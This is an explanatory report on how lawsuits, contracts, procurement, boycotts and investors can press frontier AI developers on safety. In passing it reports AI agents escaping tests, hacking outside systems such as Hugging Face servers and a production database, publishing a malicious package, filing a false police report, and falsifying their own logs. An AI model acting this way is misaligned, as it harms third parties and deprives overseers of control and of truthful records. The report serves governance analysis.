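California once let anyone bring a case under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the public. Voters ended this in 2004, after complaints that lawyers were using the law to extract settlements from small businesses. A private claimant must now have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Private claimants cannot get damages or civil penalties, but they can recover money the company took from them and, more importantly here, ask for an injunction.

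The loss needed to sue can be small. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. That time counted as a loss because the staff would otherwise have spent it on other work, and they had not spent it preparing the lawsuit. A year later the US Supreme Court was much stricter in a case about an abortion drug, ruling that an organisation cannot create federal standing just by spending money to oppose something. A nonprofit whose loss is staff time therefore has good reason to sue in a California state court.

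A private claimant may also be able to sue over a violation of SB 53 under the UCL, which prohibits unlawful business practices. California courts have allowed UCL claims based on laws that give individuals no right to sue, unless the legislature ruled this out. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalty, but the law does not mention private injunctions under the UCL, so a court would have to decide whether to allow them.

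### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX AI companies under the UCL in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked for the most ambitious order yet sought against AI developers. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

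Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
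- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No statute bans the first two by name, so the plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, which state law forbids, and is therefore unlawful under the UCL. A private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must have suffered a kind of injury that the rest of the public did not. Suing under the UCL may avoid that requirement, though the companies will probably contest this.

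Much of the evidence comes from the developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk, who has warned of "civilization destruction". It also alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The executives' statements make it hard for the companies to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But a prediction about future AI does not prove that any present model is a nuisance, and bypassing a paywall is far less serious than the catastrophes the executives describe.

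*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits base their standing on having had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten. EconoTimes reports that the complaint makes this claim for Irreplaceable in particular. The argument closely follows the theory in the Aetna case. The companies may reply that a group such as the Alliance for Secure AI exists to campaign about AI, so it has not diverted anything. Heat Initiative or Public Citizen may be in a better position because they work on many other issues, and the case can normally go ahead if one of the four plaintiffs has standing.

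The nonprofits want an injunction with two parts. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable one on the day of the complaint. The second would bar them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

The judge would need a way to decide which of two models is more capable, but a new model can easily be better at biology and worse at following instructions. The order would also leave out every developer that the nonprofits did not sue. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction much weaker. He objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. People cannot perfectly predict how aircraft and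 medicines will behave, but they still use them because they can test and monitor them.

California judges can also refuse a UCL injunction if it would involve them in complex policy that a legislature or regulator is better placed to handle. An injunction freezing most of an industry seems likely to do that. Lawyers Law360 consulted in September for *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

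States have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November (Reuters, in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's proposed order would probably be the easiest to supervise, because a judge can check whether an overseer is in place.

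Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled on the allegations. The companies will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the nonprofits lack standing or that the UCL does not cover claims like these. If the case survives, the nonprofits could use discovery to request internal incident records from five developers at once, which might be more valuable to them than their chance of winning the freeze.

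A private suit can also work against safety efforts. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI company and Google in federal court, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026). They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes a 12 September essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and public replies from the other companies' leaders agreeing with him.

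The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. Amodei had already suggested in his essay that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Even a weak antitrust suit could make a developer's lawyers nervous about joint safety commitments. A court injunction against all five developers would carry less antitrust risk, since the companies would be following a court order rather than a private agreement.

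### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, which gave him a personal connection to its promises that most critics lack. In February 2024 he sued in a California court, alleging among other things that OpenAI had broken a "founding agreement" to remain a nonprofit working for humanity's benefit. No single signed contract had that name, and he relied heavily on emails and the company's founding documents. He dropped the case that June and filed another in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the charitable purpose of his donations.

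In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the value of the claim at $150 billion. The issues before the jury included whether Musk had waited too long to sue. Four weeks after the verdict, a judge dismissed a trade-secret suit that Musk's company xAI had brought against OpenAI (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

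Musk won no remedy, but discovery revealed much about how OpenAI's leaders had behaved. In a deposition, which is testimony under oath before trial, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the board in 2023, in which he accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also testified that the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after it fired Altman. In private notes from 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worried that it would be a lie to claim to be committed to the nonprofit and then turn it into a business a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the notes selectively.

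Discovery in Musk's case against OpenAI revealed information that no published policy or system card would have included. But the documents came out because they were relevant to his claims, which were mostly about money and control. Discovery was therefore unlikely to show how OpenAI contained its models. Courts also let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential, so a claimant may see important safety records but be unable to publish them.

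Discovery can burden outsiders too. In 2025 OpenAI used the Musk case to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, for information about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. The Midas Project and Encode denied taking his money, and some recipients described the subpoenas as intimidation. A small watchdog may have to use weeks of staff time and a large part of its budget to respond to such a subpoena, even when it is not a party to the case.

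### Chatbot suits that came before product changes

Families have had more success than Musk. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful relationship with one of its characters. *Ensuring AI Safety*, by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots said, but the judge let most of the case proceed.

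A year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the decision, so the lawsuit was one pressure among several. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

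The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Edelson (2026), the law firm representing them, says his death followed months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint asked for damages and for an injunction requiring parental controls, among other protections. A week later, OpenAI announced that it would release parental controls within a month, and it released them at the end of September. It denied responsibility for the death, saying Adam had broken its terms of use and ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

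OpenAI has since added age prediction and a more protective default for users whose age it is unsure about. News From The States reports that when Florida sued in 2026, the company described these measures as "industry leading". It is hard to know how many OpenAI would have introduced anyway. The first came so soon after the Raines' complaint that some of the work must already have been under way, but the suit and its publicity very probably made the company move faster.

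In newer cases, claimants argue that a developer must protect people who never used its product. Edelson also represents claimants suing OpenAI over a mass shooting in Canada. They allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police about the shooter's conversations, closed the account, and did nothing when the shooter opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly shortly before the claimants sued. It is still unsettled whether the company had a legal duty to report the shooter and whether a report would have prevented the attack.

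*The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) compares the current lawsuits against AI developers with the product cases against cigarette makers and social media companies. The comparison works best for chatbot cases, which each have an identifiable victim and a written record of what the chatbot did.

### The case for governing frontier AI through tort law

Tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, lets people sue over wrongful harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that it can partly make up for the lack of proper regulation now and remain useful once regulation exists. A court can judge whether a developer took sensible precautions after seeing what happened, whereas a regulator has to write rules before it knows what next year's models will do. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one agency.

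Liability can also make companies do more than regulations require. Courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not conclusive proof, so a developer that meets a weak standard can still lose a lawsuit. This would matter a great deal under SB 53, since developers write their own safety frameworks.

The most serious objection to private suits is that they may not deter catastrophes. A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so if a much smaller disaster would already bankrupt it, the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to avoid a $1 trillion one. The people harmed may also not be alive to sue. Insurance might not help. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic has told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

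Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that when a developer causes limited harm that could easily have been much worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a careless test does $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $1 billion, so the developer might have to pay roughly that much on top of the $10 million.

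The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit them to less than $100 million in this example. A court would also need a credible source for the 1 in 1,000 figure, and no one has a reliable way to estimate such figures. Weil's idea would probably need legislation, and even then it would apply only after a smaller accident had happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that regulation has to deal with the largest risks.

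Causation is also hard to prove. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and several companies may have modified or hosted the model. Legislatures could shift the burden of proof. They could also require developers to keep detailed logs, which would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where agents falsified parts of their own records.

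Judges and juries also lack the technical knowledge to tell whether a developer's containment was good enough. Courts have the same difficulty in cases about surgery and aircraft design, where they rely on expert witnesses and industry standards. However, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading AI researchers have close ties to the companies, which could make independent experts hard to find. METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face attack suggests that some exist, although OpenAI decided what they could examine.

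Most viable claims end in settlements, which set no precedent and often have secret terms, so the law can develop slowly even when there are many cases. The threat of long litigation can still change what a company does, as the chatbot cases suggest, and the court filings usually remain public. In a class action, where a few claimants represent many others, a judge has to approve any settlement, so its main terms normally become public too.

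Fear of liability could also make developers less safe. A company may decide not to investigate a risk if its findings could later help a claimant prove negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, or holding them strictly liable for certain harms, so that ignorance would be no defence. However, strict liability could discourage useful products whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer.

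The developers most willing to release a dangerous model may be those that most underestimate its risks, and a company that believes its model will never harm anyone has little fear of being sued. Requiring every developer to take basic precautions, however safe it thinks its model is, addresses this overconfidence better than increasing the damages courts can award.

### What a suit costs and how long it takes

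Filing a civil case costs about $400 to $450 in the California courts where most of these suits are, but lawyers, experts and document review cost far more. Lawyers for injured people often work for a share of the money recovered, commonly about a third, so they tend to choose cases with sympathetic victims and large potential damages. A UCL claim for an injunction produces no damages to share. A California court can order the losing side to pay the lawyers of a claimant who enforced an important public right, but a nonprofit has to fund the case or find lawyers willing to wait for payment until it wins.

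The largest sum came from a copyright case unrelated to safety. Soni reports in *Apple Accused of AI Copyright Infringement by SUNY Professors* that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors over pirated books, when it might have faced as much as $1 trillion in damages at trial. The potential damages were so high because copyright law sets an amount for each work, and the authors did not have to prove their losses from each copy. No comparable law sets damages for each AI agent that escapes from a test.

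Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a tort case can take several years, or even decades, to reach a final judgment. Musk's dispute with OpenAI was fairly quick by that standard, at about 27 months from his first complaint to the verdict, and he could afford any lawyer he wanted. OpenAI's main models went from GPT-4 to the GPT-5 series in that time.

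## Writing safety terms into contracts with customers and suppliers

A company that buys from a developer, or sells to it, can secure a right to act before anything goes wrong. A developer's safety framework gives the public no contractual rights, but if a bank makes the framework part of its purchase agreement, a developer that breaks the framework also breaks its contract with the bank. The bank can then sue even if nobody was hurt, though the main difficulty is getting the developer to agree to such a contract.

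### Clauses that make a promise enforceable

Five kinds of clause do most of the work.

| Clause | What the counterparty gains | How a developer can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the developer follows its safety framework | A claim if this is untrue, even if the developer was not careless | Keep the right to rewrite the framework |
| Duty to report incidents | Early warning | Start the clock only when it has confirmed an incident |
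| Audit right | Access to records, or an inspection | Limit it to the systems that serve this customer |
| Right to suspend or terminate | A lawful way to stop using the model and paying for it | Keep a minimum payment that continues regardless |
| Service credits or damages | Money | Cap the amount at a few months' fees |

A warranty is a statement that one side of a contract guarantees to be true. A warranty that a developer follows its safety framework is only as precise as the framework, so it adds very little if the framework only provides that the developer "may consider" a pause. The customer can solve this by naming the tests and safeguards it cares about in the warranty.

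Damages are of limited use here because a customer usually loses nothing when its supplier's agents attack somebody else. Service credits avoid this problem because the two sides agree on the sum in advance. Cloud companies already use them for outages, refunding part of the monthly fee if a service is unavailable for too long. But American courts treat an agreed sum far larger than any likely loss as a penalty and will not enforce it. The right to suspend payment is therefore often worth more than the credit.

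### A sample clause and what happens after a breach

A large customer might ask for something like this:

> The Developer warrants that it follows the safety framework in force on the date of this agreement, in internal tests as well as for released models. It shall tell the Customer within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect that it has broken the framework or that a model has escaped the limits of a test. The Customer may then appoint an independent assessor, and the Developer shall give the assessor the relevant records within ten days. If the Developer misses either deadline, or does not correct a breach within 30 days, the Customer may suspend use and payment until the assessor confirms that the problem is fixed, and may terminate after a further 60 days. The Developer shall credit the Customer 10% of the monthly fee for each month in which a breach continues. The Customer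 may share any notice with a public enforcer.

Suppose a bank paying OpenAI $2 million a month had signed this before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI arguably had reasonable grounds for suspicion by 5 July, when its responders found that someone or something had taken control of Artifactory. So it would have had to tell the bank by 8 July, three days before the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The bank alone might not have stopped the tests, but someone outside the company would have been asking about them.

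If OpenAI had sent no notice, the bank would have learned of the attack from the public disclosure on 21 July. It could then have written to OpenAI identifying the breach, suspended payment and appointed an assessor. The assessor would have been entitled to the records by 31 July, almost four weeks before OpenAI published its full report. The bank would also have received a credit of $200,000 for July and could have terminated the contract in September.

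OpenAI could have answered that nobody yet understood what the agents were doing. An arbitrator or judge would have had to settle the dispute, and if the bank had lost, it would have been in breach and owed the fees it had withheld. The bank would also have needed another model ready, or its own staff would have suffered most from the suspension.

Customers who want to hear about safety incidents promptly should require developers to review their test records at fixed intervals, as well as to report suspected incidents. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. Anthropic found that one Claude model had got into a production database and that another had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded. A duty to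 report suspicions would not have helped customers before that review, because Anthropic had not yet checked the transcripts.

### Who has enough bargaining power

A developer will accept strict terms only from a customer or supplier that it would struggle to replace and that could manage without the deal.

| Counterparty | Position | How easily a developer can replace it | How easily it can walk away |
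|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia sells most AI chips; TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones | Nvidia slowly, TSMC hardly at all | Easily, while other buyers are waiting |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over 60% of the market between them | Over months or years | With difficulty, since all three hold stakes in developers |
| Large business customers | Each provides a small share of revenue | Fairly easily | In days for a chatbot, months for a built-in model |
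| Individual subscribers | Typically pay about $20 a month | Very easily, unless many leave together | In minutes |
| Governments | Moderate spending, but they also make the rules | Commercially, yes | In days to months |

Estimates from 2025 put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at around 80 to 90%. Developers have some alternatives. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. TSMC is harder to avoid because it manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC is known to have made a developer's safety practices a condition of sale. A chip maker also loses most of its control over chips once it delivers them, though it can refuse the next order.

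A cloud provider supplies computing power continuously and can cut it off. In January 2021 Amazon suspended Parler, a social network, about a day after giving notice, saying that Parler had broken its terms by failing to remove threats of violence. Parler was offline for roughly a month, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. A frontier developer would be harder to cut off because it spends billions of dollars on computing power and usually buys it from several providers. No single provider controls access. In late 2025 Synergy Research Group, which tracks the industry, estimated that Amazon had 29% of the cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%.

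Business customers can often switch AI providers with small software changes, but few do. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, found that 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year, while far more had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Losing a single customer would also have little effect on a large developer's finances. The bank's payments would be about 0.05% of revenue for a developer taking in $50 billion a year. A hundred such customers could withhold $200 million a month, nearly 5% of the developer's revenue, which it would certainly notice.

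There is little public sign that large customers suspended their contracts over the attacks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic did respond to business customers' concerns by introducing a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). However, this system does not keep Anthropic's own tests contained. OpenAI and Anthropic also temporarily halted some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Customers may have asked for this privately, though the companies were already under pressure from governments and the press.

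### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft has been OpenAI's investor, cloud provider and customer at once, so it has had more bargaining power over a frontier developer than almost anyone else. In October 2025 the two companies published a summary of a revised agreement, under which Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's business and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

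Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The revised agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had. According to the summary, the agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the summary did not define "appropriate". The companies were evidently able to agree on outside verification when a great deal of money depended on the answer. They could do the same for safety, for example by having a panel decide whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold.

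An earlier safety arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI did not work well. Their joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review major models before release. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft, which was the powerful counterparty but also the one in a hurry, first denied using the model, then acknowledged that it had run a small test before the board reviewed it.

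### Safety conditions in public procurement

Governments can put the same terms into many contracts at once. American defence contracts already require contractors to report cyber incidents affecting the Defense Department's protected information within 72 hours of discovering them, and to preserve the evidence for at least 90 days. Congress or an agency could extend these requirements to loss-of-control incidents.

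A false promise to a federal agency can also cost far more than one to a private customer. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and the buyer of one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts. If a developer warranted to an agency that it followed its safety framework, an employee who knew otherwise would have a financial reason to report it.

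In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency terminates a contract because the developer broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the developer must pay for removing the model. The order doesn't address catastrophic risk, but an agency could write a contract that applies the same remedy when a developer violates its safety framework.

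The European Union publishes model clauses that public bodies can copy when they buy AI systems. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, human oversight and audits. The clauses are optional and mostly concern the product being bought, so a city council that used them would learn little about how a developer tests its unreleased models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

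A buyer can also press a developer to loosen its limits, as the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, did with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in all of the department's contracts to buy AI.

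Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth told the company that the department had plenty of other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

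Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day a senior defence official was still exchanging draft contract terms with Anthropic's chief executive and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

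Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, but accepted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a customer may reject a vendor's terms, but the government may not use powers outside the deal to punish the vendor for insisting on them.

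The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) had made a similar case against Lin's decision, arguing that the military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

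On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation the panel upheld remains in force unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

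The department has meanwhile replaced Claude. Some civilian agencies had cut off access within days of the president's order, but the military took about seven months. It missed its August target because Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, an intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report relaying the BBC. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the department did find other suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI.

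The department's spending was only part of its leverage. It could also threaten Anthropic's business with others, in a way no private customer could. Its main agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if the measures stood. More than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted the company, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

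The California court's order also shows that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, so it depended on the department to obey the contract. A customer who accepts only a warranty about a developer's internal tests similarly has to trust the developer, so the contract also needs reporting and audit clauses.

### What a consumer boycott can do

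Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the app about four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Within days Sam Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced extra wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

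The boycott probably contributed to this, but some OpenAI employees had also objected, and the company kept the contract. In September, Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving three million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok.

The direct cost of a boycott is modest. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.5% of its revenue. The developer may worry more about its reputation and about users getting used to a rival. Campaigners also need an issue that people can grasp quickly. Military surveillance is one, but it would be much harder to persuade a million people to switch chatbots over the security of a software package server.

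### Why counterparties may not enforce their rights

Most customers and suppliers want the developer to grow. A chip maker sells more chips when developers train larger models, and a cloud provider with shares in a developer profits from both the shares and the computing it sells. A business customer that has built its products around a model may fear losing access more than a distant accident. Such companies may never ask for safety terms. Those that have them can waive a breach in return for a discount, and outsiders may never find out.

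Contracts are usually confidential. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the DC Circuit's September ruling on Anthropic could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

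A contract can address some of this by giving enforcement rights to someone who does not profit from it. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, over 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions on factory safety. The unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2018 one brand settled a case for $2.3 million. A customer could name a safety organisation as a beneficiary of its contract with a developer, entitled to receive incident notices and enforce the audit clause. But the clothing brands were far more powerful than the factories they bought from, and few customers have that advantage over OpenAI or Google.

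### Antitrust limits on acting together

Customers would have more bargaining power as a group, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If five large banks agreed not to buy from any developer that refused an audit clause, a developer could sue them for an illegal group boycott. Courts treat some boycotts as automatically illegal and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. It is hard to predict how they would judge the banks' agreement.

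Good intentions are not a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more, although many people thought the higher pay was justified. Consumers have more freedom to act together. In 1982 the court held that the First Amendment protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. The organisers wanted political change and did not compete with the shops.

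Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately. They should avoid agreeing with each other on which developers to drop or when to suspend payment. A nonprofit or standards body could publish a model safety clause, and each buyer could choose whether to use it without promising the others anything. Businesses can also lobby together for a law requiring such clauses, since antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. Even separate decisions can attract a lawsuit. Parler accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter, but the judge saw almost no evidence of an agreement and refused to grant an injunction.

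Federal antitrust law does not apply to the US government itself, so federal agencies could adopt the same safety clause and enforce it together.

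## Pressure from investors and insurers

Like customers, investors and insurers can set conditions for doing business with a developer, and both may lose money if it causes a disaster. But investors also profit when the developer grows quickly, whereas insurers do best when there are no claims to pay.

### Conditions on new money

An investor has the most influence before it pays, because afterwards it has only the rights it negotiated. It can ask for a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, regular reports on incidents, or an outside audit before the deal closes. It can also pay in instalments and hold back the later ones until the company meets a condition.

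The largest developers now raise so much money that they can usually refuse an investor with awkward demands. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. However, he puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need more money. If several large investors asked for the same safeguard in a later funding round, they would be harder to refuse.

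Some funders have given AI developers money partly to influence safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries that AI could cause human extinction, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had earlier obtained a board seat at OpenAI through a grant. However, the money also helps the developer build more powerful models.

### Shareholder proposals

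Anyone who has held at least $2,000 of shares in a listed American company for three years can normally put a proposal to its annual meeting, and larger holders qualify sooner. The shareholder sends the company a text of up to 500 words, the company prints it with the board's reply, and shareholders vote. Most proposals ask the company for a report. The board can ignore a proposal even if it passes, but directors who do so risk losing votes at the next board election.

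In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding shareholder proposals, so companies can now exclude them more easily.

Large investors can also press a company directly. In June 2026 a coalition managing $1.15 trillion asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund supported the effort.

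Many investors who ask about AI are more worried about wasted money than about safety. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions possible existential risks, but in its proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks the companies to disclose what they earn from their AI spending.

### How founders can outvote everyone else

Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of the total vote at Meta because he holds a class of shares with ten votes each (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). He can therefore defeat a shareholder proposal even if every other shareholder votes for it.

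The table applies this to Meta's 2026 votes, using the percentages in *Meta AGM Results*. The last column assumes that Zuckerberg held the same 60.6% at the time and voted against each proposal, and that all other shareholders voted. If some did not vote, support among those who did was higher.

| Proposal at Meta in 2026 | Share of all votes | Minimum support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
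| Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 26% |
| Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 17% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 51% |
| End the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | 67% |

At least two-thirds of the Meta votes outside Zuckerberg's control went to ending his extra votes, but the proposal still failed easily. The AI proposals had much less support, and most outside shareholders probably opposed them too. A 2024 proposal from Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, came closer to winning a majority of the outside votes. It asked Meta to report on misinformation from generative AI and won about 17% of the total vote, which was between 43% and slightly over half of the outside votes, depending on how many shareholders took part.

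Alphabet's founders also hold shares with ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that without these shares, support for giving every share one vote would have been 96% instead of 31%. Only one other result, the vote on executive pay, would have changed, so the AI proposals would still have failed.

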